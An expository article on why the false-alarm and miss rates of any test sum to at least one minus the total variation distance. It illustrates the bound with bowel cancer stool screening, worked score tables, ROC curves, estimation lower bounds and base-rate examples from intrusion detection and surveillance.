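# Why no test can eliminate both false alarms and misses when the evidence overlaps: the total variation limit

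## What are the two errors, and what is overlapping evidence?

A rule that sorts cases into two kinds can raise a false alarm over a harmless case or miss a case it should have caught. Evidence overlaps when both kinds of case can produce it. A basic result in hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that studies such rules, is that any rule's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least one minus the total variation distance. This distance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the distribution of evidence differs between the two kinds of case.

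Bowel cancer screening is an everyday example. England's screening programme posts a home kit, the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), every two years to people aged 50 to 74. The kit measures the blood in a small stool sample. Bowel tumours often bleed, so blood is evidence of cancer. But some tumours bleed very little, and some people without cancer have blood in their stool. The programme therefore has to pick a level of blood above which it refers people for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

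In 2026 England began to lower that level from 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool to 80. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), the change could find around 600 more cancers early each year and will require 35% more screening colonoscopies. The modelling in the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) gives similar figures, with 663 more cancers found and 36% more positive results.

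Most screening programmes cannot measure the two error rates exactly, because they only give colonoscopies to people whom the test flags. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* (Ola, Seum and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 7,398 people in Germany who all had a colonoscopy, whatever their stool sample showed. At England's old cutoff of 120, the test missed 44.4% of the cancers and flagged 1.1% of the people with neither cancer nor an advanced precancerous growth. At 80, it missed 24.1% and flagged 1.7%. At 8.5, the cutoff in Flanders, it missed only 1.9% but flagged 13.7%. The group contained just 54 cancers, so the miss rates are rough. Across the eleven cutoffs in the study, the two error rates never add up to less than about 15%.

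### Sources, evidence and tests

Suppose that each case comes from one of two sources. The null source, P, is the probability distribution of the evidence for harmless or ordinary cases. The alternative source, Q, is the distribution for the cases we want to catch. We assume for now that P and Q are each a single known distribution, which Mao (2022) calls a simple hypothesis in *Hypothesis Testing*. A composite hypothesis allows a family of distributions, and its theory builds on the simple case.

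Evidence means everything that the test may observe about a case. For the stool test, the evidence is one number. If the programme decided to use the patient's age too, the evidence would be a pair of numbers, P and Q would be distributions over pairs, and the overlap between them might well be smaller. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, stresses that a different observation makes a different statistical experiment. Any claim about unavoidable error therefore applies only to a particular body of evidence.

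A test is any rule that maps evidence to "flag" or "pass". We can write it as a function φ, where φ(x) is the probability of flagging a case whose evidence is x. An ordinary test uses only the values 0 and 1. A randomised test may use values in between, so it can flag one case and pass another with identical evidence. Randomised tests would be a poor way to decide who gets a colonoscopy, but including them makes the limit stronger, because it then also applies to any random mixture of tests.

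The two error rates are then

FPR = Σ P(x) φ(x)

FNR = Σ Q(x) (1 − φ(x)),

where the sums run over all possible pieces of evidence, and integrals replace them when the evidence is continuous. The false positive rate, FPR, is the probability of flagging a case from P. Statisticians call this mistake a type I error. The false negative rate, FNR, is the probability of passing a case from Q, a type II error or miss. Medical papers usually report the complements: sensitivity is 1 − FNR, which is also the true positive rate (TPR), and specificity is 1 − FPR.

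Each rate is conditional on the source. Bates and Torres (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, write the first as a probability under the null distribution and the second as a probability under the alternative. Neither formula contains the base rate, the share of all cases that come from Q.

Njor, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *The optimal cut‐off value in fit‐based colorectal cancer screening*, followed 531,828 participants in the Danish programme for two years. The test missed 461 of the 2,547 people who turned out to have cancer, so the FNR was 18.1%. It flagged 33,496 of the 529,281 who did not, so the FPR was 6.3%. If cancer were ten times as common in Denmark, but blood levels within each group followed the same distributions, we would expect about 4,610 misses among 25,470 cancers, which is still 18.1%. The FPR would also stay the same. The share of flagged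 people who really have cancer would rise a great deal, which matters for where to set the threshold.

A change in the sources themselves can change the error rates. At the level of 120, Ola's group found a sensitivity of 40.0% among people in their fifties and 61.5% among those aged 60 to 79. With so few cancers, the gap may be partly noise. If it is real, it comes from a difference in how much blood the tumours of younger and older people leave in the stool, which is a difference in Q and not in how common cancer is at each age.

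### Measuring the overlap

Suppose the evidence is a score from 1 to 4, and high scores are more common among the cases the test should catch.

| Score | P | Q | Absolute difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

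Every score can come from either source. A score of 4 is ten times as likely under Q as under P, which is strong evidence for Q, but one in twenty harmless cases also scores 4.

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, where an event is any set of scores. For the set {4}, the difference is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. For {3, 4}, it is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and none of the sixteen possible sets gives a larger difference, so TV = 0.60.

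We can get the same number without searching through events by adding up the absolute differences in the table and taking half, which gives 1.20 / 2 = 0.60. Q exceeds P at scores 3 and 4, by a total of 0.60. Since P and Q each sum to one, P must exceed Q by the same 0.60 on the remaining scores. The absolute differences count both excesses, so their sum is twice the largest gap.

The last column of the table gives a third way to compute TV. It lists the probability that the two sources share at each score, and its sum, 0.40, is the overlap. TV is one minus the overlap, which is again 0.60. Schnell shows this using the fact that the smaller of two numbers a and b equals half of (a + b − |a − b|). Here a and b are the two sources' probabilities for a given score. Over all scores, the a's sum to one and so do the b's, so the overlap is one minus half the summed absolute differences, or one minus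 TV.

*Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Nobel, 2023) gives all three forms for continuous evidence, where the overlap is the area that lies under both density curves. The largest gap connects TV to tests, because choosing which scores to flag means choosing an event. The half-sum is the easiest to compute, and the overlap is the easiest to picture.

### What the thresholds achieve

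The natural tests for the four-score example are thresholds: flag every case at or above some score.

| Scores flagged | FPR | FNR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest sum is 0.40, which equals the overlap. Rules that don't use a threshold do no better. For example, flagging scores 2 and 4 while passing 1 and 3 gives 0.35 for each error, a sum of 0.70. Randomising does not help either. If we flag every 4 and a randomly chosen third of the 3s, the FPR is 0.10, which no threshold gives, and the FNR is 0.40, for a sum of 0.50. The next section proves that no rule gets below 0.40. *Lecture Notes 27* states the general result as Le Cam's lemma.

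The limit applies to the sum of the two error rates, so one of them can still be zero. Flagging everyone trivially eliminates misses. A later lecture in the course that Bates taught, *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024* (2024), gives a less trivial example. P spreads its probability evenly from −1 to 1, and Q spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 2. They overlap from 0 to 1, and TV is 1/2. A rule that flags every value above 1 never raises a false alarm, since P cannot produce such a value, but it misses half of the cases from Q. The two error rates therefore add up to 1/2, the lowest sum possible for this P and Q.

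### The ROC curve

A detector that outputs a score defines a family of tests, one for each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR of these tests against their FPR as the threshold moves. For the four-score example, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, passes through (0.05, 0.50), (0.20, 0.80) and (0.50, 0.95), and ends at (1, 1). The straight lines between these points represent randomised tests that mix neighbouring thresholds.

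A test that ignores the evidence and flags a fixed fraction of cases at random has TPR equal to FPR, so it lies on the diagonal. The curve's height above the diagonal is TPR − FPR, and the error sum is one minus that height. The threshold that minimizes the error sum is therefore the one where the curve is highest above the diagonal. In the example, this is the point (0.20, 0.80), where the height is 0.60.

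Njor and colleagues drew this curve for the Danish programme. The sum of the errors was smallest, at 0.229, with a cut-off of 45 nanograms of haemoglobin per millilitre (equivalent to 9 micrograms per gram), where sensitivity was 87.3% and specificity 89.8%. This error sum depends on an estimate. Denmark offered colonoscopies only to people above 100 nanograms, so the researchers had to estimate how many cancers a lower cut-off would have caught.

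The Danish figure is also well above the roughly 15% in the German data, but the two figures measure different things. The Danish study counts everyone without cancer as a null case, including people with precancerous growths, while the German false positive rate leaves out anyone with an advanced growth. Because the null sources differ, we should expect them to overlap with cancer to different degrees.

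Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a random case from Q scores higher than a random case from P, with ties counting as half. Random flagging gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four-score detector has an AUROC of 0.86. The systematic review *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection* reports values from 0.76 to 0.97 for the stool test across eight studies of people without symptoms.

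The AUROC does not determine the smallest error sum, because it averages over every threshold, while the smallest sum depends on one point of the curve. For example, a detector with only two outputs that flags 14% of the cases from P and 86% of the cases from Q also has an AUROC of 0.86, but its error sum is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the four-score detector.

### The two extremes

TV is 0 only when P and Q are the same distribution. The evidence then carries no information about the source, and every test has error rates that add up to one. TV is 1 only when some event has probability one under one source and zero under the other. A test that checks for that event makes neither error. When TV is between 0 and 1, a test may be extremely useful, but it cannot bring both error rates to zero.

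Two distributions can look almost identical on a graph and still have a TV of 1. In an example from Nobel, we toss a fair coin n times, count +1 for each head and −1 for each tail, and divide the total by the square root of n. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the result approaches the bell curve as n grows. A test that only checks whether a value lies above or below some threshold soon becomes nearly useless for telling this result from a true draw from the bell curve. Yet the TV between them is 1 for every n. The result can take only n + 1 values, and a draw from the bell curve has probability zero of hitting any of them, so a test that checks whether the number is one of those values has zero probability of error.

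## Why can no test bring the error sum below one minus total variation?

Take any test that does not randomise, and let A be the set of evidence that it flags. Its FPR is P(A) and its FNR is 1 − Q(A). Therefore

FPR + FNR = P(A) + 1 − Q(A)

= 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

≥ 1 − TV.

The first two lines only rearrange the definitions. The third holds because A is an event, and no event has a gap larger than TV. *Lecture Notes 27* gives essentially this proof. The proof works for any set A, so the limit applies to both a doctor and a neural network, even though they may flag very different sets of evidence.

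A randomised test has no fixed set A, since it flags evidence x with probability φ(x). For such a test we can add up the two errors at each piece of evidence:

FPR + FNR = Σ [P(x) φ(x) + Q(x) (1 − φ(x))].

The bracket is a weighted average of P(x) and Q(x), so it is never below the smaller of the two. The whole sum is therefore at least the sum of these smaller probabilities, which is the overlap, or 1 − TV. Rinaldo and Kim state the result in this form in *Topics in High Dimensional Statistics II* (2015), where φ can take any value from 0 to 1.

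The bracket shows how much each piece of evidence x adds to the error sum. Flagging x adds P(x) to the false alarm rate, and passing it adds Q(x) to the miss rate. If both sources can produce x, both probabilities are positive, so either verdict adds some error.

### The test that attains the limit

The best verdict at each x adds the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) to the error sum. That means flagging x when Q(x) is greater than P(x). This is the likelihood ratio test with a threshold of 1, since it flags x when the ratio Q(x)/P(x) exceeds 1. Its error sum is exactly the overlap, because it adds the smaller of the two probabilities at every x. The four-score example works out as follows.

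| Score | Likelihood ratio | Verdict | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.05 (misses) |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.15 (misses) |
| 3 | 2 | Flag | 0.15 (false alarms) |
| 4 | 10 | Flag | 0.05 (false alarms) |

Both error rates are 0.20, and their sum is 0.40, as the limit requires.

If some piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, both verdicts add the same amount to the error sum, so there can be several best tests. Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Le Cam’s Method*, pass such evidence, while Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, flag it, and the two tests have the same error sum.

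Kandasamy and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratio test is optimal by comparing it with any other test one region at a time. Where the two tests agree, they make the same errors. Where they disagree, the other test adds the larger of P(x) and Q(x) to its error sum instead of the smaller, so its error sum is higher by the difference between them. For example, the rule that flags scores 2 and 4 disagrees with the likelihood ratio test at scores 2 and 3. Each disagreement adds 0.15, which raises the error sum from 0.40 to 0.70.

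### A second proof, by coupling

Another proof makes it easier to see why the inequality holds. We draw a harmless case and a case from Q jointly, in a way that often gives both the same evidence.

In the four-score example, P and Q share a total probability of 0.40, made up of 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05 at scores 1 to 4. Suppose we toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.40. If it lands heads, we draw one score from the shared part, where scores 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, and give that score to both cases. If it lands tails, we draw a separate score for each case, using what remains of P for the harmless case and what remains of Q for the other. The harmless case then gets a 1 with probability 0.75 or a 2 with probability 0.25, and the other case gets a 3 with probability 0.25 or a 4 with probability 0.75.

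Each case alone still follows its own distribution. The harmless case scores 1 with probability 0.40 × 0.125 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.50, which matches P, as do the probabilities of the other scores. Probability theorists call a joint draw like this a coupling.

When the coin lands heads, the two cases have the same score. If the test flags that score, it raises a false alarm on the harmless case, and if it passes the score, it misses the case from Q, so it makes exactly one error either way. A randomised test might make no errors or two on a particular pair, but its expected number of errors is still φ(x) + (1 − φ(x)) = 1. Since heads comes up 40% of the time, any test makes at least 0.40 errors per pair on average.

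The average number of errors per pair is FPR + FNR, because each case follows the distribution of its own source. This average doesn't depend on how we pair the cases, so the result also holds when real cases arrive one at a time. The same argument works for any other P and Q, with their overlap in place of 0.40.

The likelihood ratio test also shows that no coupling can make the two scores agree more than 40% of the time. If one did, every test would have an error sum above 0.40, but the likelihood ratio test does not. So 1 − TV is also the highest probability with which a joint simulation of P and Q can produce the same evidence from both.

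### What the inequality excludes

Neyman and Pearson (1933) wrote in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that the two kinds of error "can rarely be eliminated completely". The inequality implies that a test can eliminate both only when the two sources have no overlap, where total variation is 1.

If the sources overlap, either the false alarm rate or the miss rate must be at least half the overlap. With an overlap of 0.40, for example, the two rates add up to at least 0.40, so they cannot both be below 0.20. Rinaldo and Kim use this bound to limit how low the worse of the two errors can be. In the four-score example, the likelihood ratio test reaches this bound.

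Either error rate can be zero, but the other may then be much higher than the inequality requires. A guard with an FPR of zero can flag only evidence that is impossible under P. In the four-score example, harmless cases produce every score, so this guard catches nothing and its error sum is 1. Similarly, a guard that never misses has to flag everything that Q can produce, which in this example means flagging every case.

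Allowing a few false alarms helps only a little. With an FPR of 1%, this guard can catch at most 10% of the cases from Q, by flagging a randomly chosen fifth of the 4s.

In some problems, certain evidence is impossible under one source. Neyman and Pearson mention the question of whether a bag contains a black ball. Drawing a black ball proves that it does. So a rule that reports a black ball only when the sample contains one never raises a false alarm, but it misses whenever the bag contains a black ball and the sample doesn't.

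The inequality also applies only to tests that must flag or pass every case. A rule that can leave cases undecided can avoid both errors, because an undecided case is neither a false alarm nor a miss. In the earlier example, P spreads its probability evenly from −1 to 1 and Q from 0 to 2. A rule that flags values above 1, passes values below 0 and leaves the rest undecided never makes a mistake, but it decides only half of the cases from each source. In the four-score example, an error-free rule would have to leave every case undecided.

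The limit applies to probabilities, not to any particular batch of cases. The best four-score test classifies each case correctly with probability 0.80, so if we apply it to ten harmless cases and ten cases from Q, it gets all twenty right about 1% of the time. A test can therefore get a perfect result on a small trial even when the overlap is large.

### A ceiling on the true positive rate

Since FNR is 1 − TPR, we can rewrite the inequality as

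TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Chakraborty and colleagues write the right-hand side as the smaller of FPR + TV and 1, because no rate can exceed 1. On the ROC plot, FPR + TV is a line parallel to the diagonal and TV above it, and no detector's curve can rise above that line.

Medical researchers rate diagnostic tests by Youden's index, TPR − FPR, which is the height above the ROC diagonal. The inequality implies that the index is at most TV, and the likelihood ratio test attains that maximum.

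This also means that any working test gives a lower bound on TV. The smallest estimated error sum in the Danish bowel cancer programme was 0.229. If that estimate is right, the TV between blood levels in people with and without cancer is at least 0.771.

Away from the best threshold, the ceiling on TPR is often far higher than the TPR a test can achieve. At an FPR of 1%, the ceiling for the four-score detector is 61%, but the true maximum is 10%. Anyone who needs a very low false alarm rate should look at the ROC curve near its left edge, because TV alone does not determine how many cases they can catch there.

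### What TV implies about the AUROC

Because the ceiling applies at every FPR, it also limits the area under the whole curve. The ceiling rises from TV at the left edge of the plot and reaches 1 where FPR equals 1 − TV. The part of the unit square above it is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

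Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this bound by integration and applied it to AI-written text.

There is also a lower bound for the best detector, which uses the likelihood ratio itself as its score. Let a be the FPR of the likelihood ratio test with a threshold of 1, and let b be its TPR. The detector's curve passes through the point (a, b), where b − a = TV. The curve also lies on or above the straight lines from (0, 0) to that point and from that point to (1, 1), because we can reach every point on those lines by mixing two tests at random, and no such mixture beats the best test at the same FPR. The area under the two lines is

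ab/2 + (1 − a)(b + 1)/2 = (1 + b − a)/2 = (1 + TV)/2.

So the AUROC of the best detector lies between (1 + TV)/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. For a TV of 0.60, the range is 0.80 to 0.92. The three pairs of sources below all have a TV of 0.60 and a minimum error sum of 0.40, but their best detectors have different AUROCs.

| Possible outcomes | P | Q | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80 |
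| Four | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.92 |

Recording only whether the score is at least 3 reduces the four-score example to the two-outcome pair. This leaves TV unchanged, because 3 is the best threshold, but lowers the AUROC.

In the three-outcome pair, 60% of cases from each source produce evidence that the other source cannot produce. The remaining 40% produce an outcome that is equally likely under both sources, so it carries no information about which source produced it. A pair can reach the upper bound on the AUROC only if every outcome that both sources can produce is equally likely under each. Most pairs don't meet this condition, so their best detectors fall short of the bound.

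Chakraborty and colleagues correctly prove that the likelihood ratio test attains the minimum error sum for any two distributions, but they then treat the upper bound on the AUROC as if the test always attained that too. For a TV of 0.1, for example, they put the best detector's AUROC at 0.6, when it could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.595, depending on the pair of distributions. To attain the minimum error sum, the test's true positive rate has to reach its upper limit at only one FPR, but to attain the AUROC bound, it would have to reach that limit at every FPR.

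Sadasivan and colleagues are more careful about this. They show that their bound is tight by constructing a distribution of AI text to fit a given distribution of human text. Their construction has the same structure as the three-outcome pair. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it unnecessary, which is true for the error sum but not for the AUROC.

The mistake has little effect on their main theorem, which is about how many independent samples of text a detector needs. Replacing the upper bound on the AUROC with the lower bound in their calculation at most doubles the number of samples that suffices for a given AUROC.

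### Where the result comes from

The mathematics goes back to Neyman and Pearson, although they started from a different question. Before their work, people commonly tested a hypothesis by calculating how improbable the observations would be if the hypothesis were true. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand doubted that this could ever give reliable results. One of his examples was a group of stars that appear close together in the sky. Any exact set of distances between stars is extremely improbable if the stars are scattered by chance, so improbability alone cannot show that they form a system.

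Neyman and Pearson agreed that no test based on probability could settle whether a particular hypothesis was true. They proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run. This made the alternative hypothesis essential, because a miss rate is defined only relative to a distribution of the cases the test is meant to catch.

They fixed the FPR at a chosen level and asked which set of evidence, among all sets with that FPR, has the highest probability under the alternative. To find it, they looked for the set A that minimises

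P(A) − k Q(A),

where k is a constant. The solution is to include every x for which P(x) ≤ k Q(x), and to choose k so that the FPR comes out at the required level. Their proof compares this set with any other set that has the same FPR. Wherever the second set differs, it gives up evidence with P(x) ≤ k Q(x) and takes on evidence with P(x) > k Q(x). Both exchanges involve the same probability under P, so the second set must lose probability under Q. Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

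In the four-score example, flagging two-thirds of the 2s gives the same FPR as flagging scores 3 and 4, but it catches only 10% of the cases from Q instead of 80%.

When k = 1, the quantity that Neyman and Pearson minimised is FPR − TPR, which is the error sum minus one. Its smallest possible value is −TV, so the error sum cannot be less than 1 − TV. This limit is the k = 1 case of their argument, written in terms of the total variation distance between the two distributions.

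The 1933 paper also shows why the choice of statistic matters. Suppose we take five measurements from a normal population whose mean we know, and want to detect whether its standard deviation is twice what it should be. With an FPR of 1%, the best test uses the average squared distance from the known mean, and it misses 42% of the time. Using the ordinary sample variance, which measures distance from the sample's own mean, raises the miss rate to 49% because it discards some of the evidence.

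Many authors nevertheless call the limit Le Cam's lemma, after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, though they use the name for different statements. *Lecture Notes 27* uses it for the testing result when a fair coin chooses the source, so that the smallest probability of error is half the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues use it for the same result without the factor of one half. Rinaldo and Kim leave the testing result as an exercise that follows from Neyman and Pearson, and reserve "Le Cam Lemma" for a bound on estimation error, which they take from a 1997 paper by Bin Yu. Kandasamy and colleagues present the testing inequality, together with a further bound on the overlap, as the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Because "Le Cam's lemma" can refer to a result about choosing between two distributions or one about estimating a number, readers need to check which is meant.

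### From testing to estimation

Le Cam's two-point method turns the limit on tests into a limit on estimates. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a quantity θ, such as a population mean, from n observations. The method limits how accurate the best estimator can be in the worst case.

Pick two possible populations whose values of θ differ by δ. Any estimator gives us a test between them, since we can choose the population whose θ is closer to the estimate. Whenever this test picks the wrong population, the estimate must be at least δ/2 away from the truth. We already know that one of the test's two error rates is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV now compares the distributions of all n observations together. For at least one of the two populations, the expected error of the estimate is therefore at least

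(δ/2) × (1 − TV)/2 = δ (1 − TV)/4.

*Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) gives the full proof. The hard part is choosing the two populations, because moving them further apart makes mistakes more serious but rarer.

Kandasamy and colleagues apply the method to estimating the mean of a normal population with known standard deviation σ, under squared error. They place the two means about 1.18σ/√n apart and conclude that every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least 0.043σ²/n. The sample mean has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Another estimator might therefore improve on it by a constant factor, but none can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/n.

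Part of the gap between 0.043 and 1 comes from replacing the overlap with a cruder bound that is easier to calculate. The exact overlap gives a better result. If the means are 2.38σ/√n apart, the overlap is 0.234, so one of the error rates is at least 0.117. Each mistake puts the estimate at least 1.19σ/√n from the truth, so the expected squared error is at least 0.117 × 1.19² × σ²/n, or about 0.17σ²/n.

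The method is more useful when the best rate is not obvious. Lafferty and colleagues consider a researcher who has n noisy measurements of an unknown curve, at points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and wants to know the curve's height at 0. The researcher knows only that the curve's slope never exceeds L. The first curve to compare is a flat line at height zero. The second starts at height Lε and falls in a straight line to zero at distance ε.

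The two curves differ only within ε of the left edge, so only about nε of the measurements help to tell them apart. A smaller ε makes the curves harder to distinguish, because fewer measurements help and the difference in height is smaller, but it also reduces the error from choosing the wrong curve. The best balance has ε proportional to n^(−1/3), so no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−1/3). A simple average over a narrow bin achieves that rate. Halving the error in estimating the height of this curve at a point therefore takes eight times as many observations, compared with four times as many for estimating a mean.

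## Where should the threshold be set when some error must remain?

The test with the smallest error sum is rarely the best choice for a decision-maker. The sum adds the false alarm rate to the miss rate, so wrongly flagging one percent of the harmless cases counts the same as missing one percent of the cases we want to catch, regardless of how many there are of each or how much harm each mistake does.

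In the Danish bowel cancer data, people without cancer outnumbered people with it by 208 to one. Minimising the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate there treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 208 false alarms. That ratio might be reasonable, but it comes from the proportion of people with cancer in the data rather than from anyone's judgement of how harmful each error is.

By the Danish researchers' estimates, lowering the programme's cut-off from 100 nanograms to 45, which gives the smallest error sum, would catch about 137 more cancers and cause about 20,500 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary colonoscopy does and how much an early diagnosis helps, neither of which is included in the error sum.

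### Weighing the two errors

Let π be the base rate, c0 the cost of a false alarm and c1 the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected cost per case is

(1 − π) c0 FPR + π c1 FNR

= Σ [(1 − π) c0 P(x) φ(x) + π c1 Q(x) (1 − φ(x))].

As with the unweighted sum, we can choose the best verdict separately for each piece of evidence x. Flagging x adds (1 − π) c0 P(x) to the cost, and passing it adds π c1 Q(x). We should therefore flag x when

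Q(x)/P(x) > (1 − π) c0 / (π c1).

This is the likelihood ratio test again, with a threshold that depends on the base rate and the costs. It pays the smaller of the two amounts at every x, so the minimum expected cost is

Σ min{(1 − π) c0 P(x), π c1 Q(x)}.

If the base rate is one half and both costs are 1, the minimum expected cost is half the overlap, or (1 − TV)/2, which Schnell gives as the smallest average error of any detector. With other weights, TV no longer determines the minimum. The two-outcome and three-outcome pairs in the previous section both have a TV of 0.60, but at a base rate of 1% with unit costs, the minimum is 0.01 for the two-outcome pair and 0.004 for the other.

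We can also write the rule in terms of the probability that a case with evidence x came from Q. By Bayes' theorem, this probability is

π Q(x) / [π Q(x) + (1 − π) P(x)],

and the rule flags x when it exceeds c0/(c0 + c1). Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the result in this form. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends only on the relative cost of the errors, because the scores already take the base rate into account.

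That makes it risky to move a classifier to a new population. Suppose we developed the four-score detector on equal numbers of cases from P and Q. A score of 4 would then mean a 91% probability that the case came from Q. In a population where only 1% of cases come from Q, the same score would mean a 9% probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore corrects the score for the new base rate before comparing it with a threshold based on costs.

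Accuracy, the proportion of cases a classifier gets right, weights both kinds of error equally (c0 = c1). Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They argue that equal weighting is rarely justified. In criminal sentencing, for example, maximising accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

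### The four-score example at a 1% base rate

If false alarms and misses are equally bad and the base rate is 1%, a flag is worthwhile only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99. The highest ratio in the four-score example is 10, so the best rule never flags anything and is wrong 1% of the time. Flagging only the 4s is wrong 5.45% of the time, and flagging the 3s and 4s is wrong 20% of the time.

A rule that never flags anything is useless if the point is to catch something, which suggests that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The table shows how much worse it must be for each score to be worth flagging.

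| Score | Likelihood ratio | Flag if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 9.9 false alarms |
| 3 | 2 | 49.5 false alarms |
| 2 | 0.5 | 198 false alarms |
| 1 | 0.1 | 990 false alarms |

Suppose we flag scores 3 and 4 anyway, since that test has the smallest error sum. Among 10,000 cases, 100 come from Q and we flag 80 of them. The other 9,900 come from P and we flag 1,980 of those. Only 80 of the 2,060 flags are correct, or about 3.9%.

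This can still be the right policy. If a miss is as bad as 60 false alarms, then according to the table, this is the test to use. In the Danish programme, about 6% of the people with a positive result turned out to have cancer, but few would conclude that the programme should stop.

### Error rates, correct flags and single cases

The four-score test catches 80% of the cases from Q, but only 3.9% of its flags are correct. People often confuse these two numbers. Error rates are based on the probability of a flag when the source is known, while the share of correct flags is the probability that a flagged case came from Q. That share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all cases that come from Q.

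Schnell illustrates this with an imaginary detector of AI-written essays that flags 95% of AI essays and passes 95% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about 16%. If half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that most of a test's flags can be correct even when it flags a large proportion of the harmless cases. For example, if 99% of cases come from Q and a test flags everything, 99% of its flags are correct but its FPR is 100%.

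Flagged cases differ in their evidence, so neither number gives the probability that a particular one came from Q. In the four-score example, the 3.9% is an average over cases that scored 4, which have a 9.2% probability of coming from Q, and cases that scored 3, which have a 2.0% probability. Someone deciding what to do about a single case should use the probability for its score. Schnell notes that this probability reaches 100% only if the evidence is impossible under P.

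### Intrusion detection

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. He treated every ten records as one event, so two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

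Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate (FPR) would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. But with an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the network would have 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of the alarms would be real.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not misses, limit the usefulness of intrusion detection systems. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Raising the true positive rate from 70% to 100% improves that ratio by less than half, while false positive rates can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand. For half of the alarms to be real at his base rate, an alarm has to be about 50,000 times as likely for an intrusion as for an ordinary event.

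A low share of correct alarms does not by itself make a detector useless, as the cancer example shows. If missing an intrusion is worse than carrying out fifty investigations, then even 100 false alarms a day would be worth investigating to catch two intrusions. Axelsson argues that the security officer would soon ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. If so, false alarms don't have the constant weight that the weighted rule assumes, because each one makes the officer less likely to respond to a real intrusion.

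This is plausible, but his evidence was indirect. It came from research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, and he knew of no experiments with computer security staff. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for how long to wait before responding, to find a policy between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had FPRs at least ten times too high. Three other systems came close to his requirement, but he doubted their results would carry over to real networks. His base rate was an educated guess, and the FPR depends on what counts as one event. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm every day on this network. He therefore recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions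 one expects to detect.

### Mass surveillance

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, so they match five on average. Their chance of matching 15 or more is about 0.0226%, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is far smaller, about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000.

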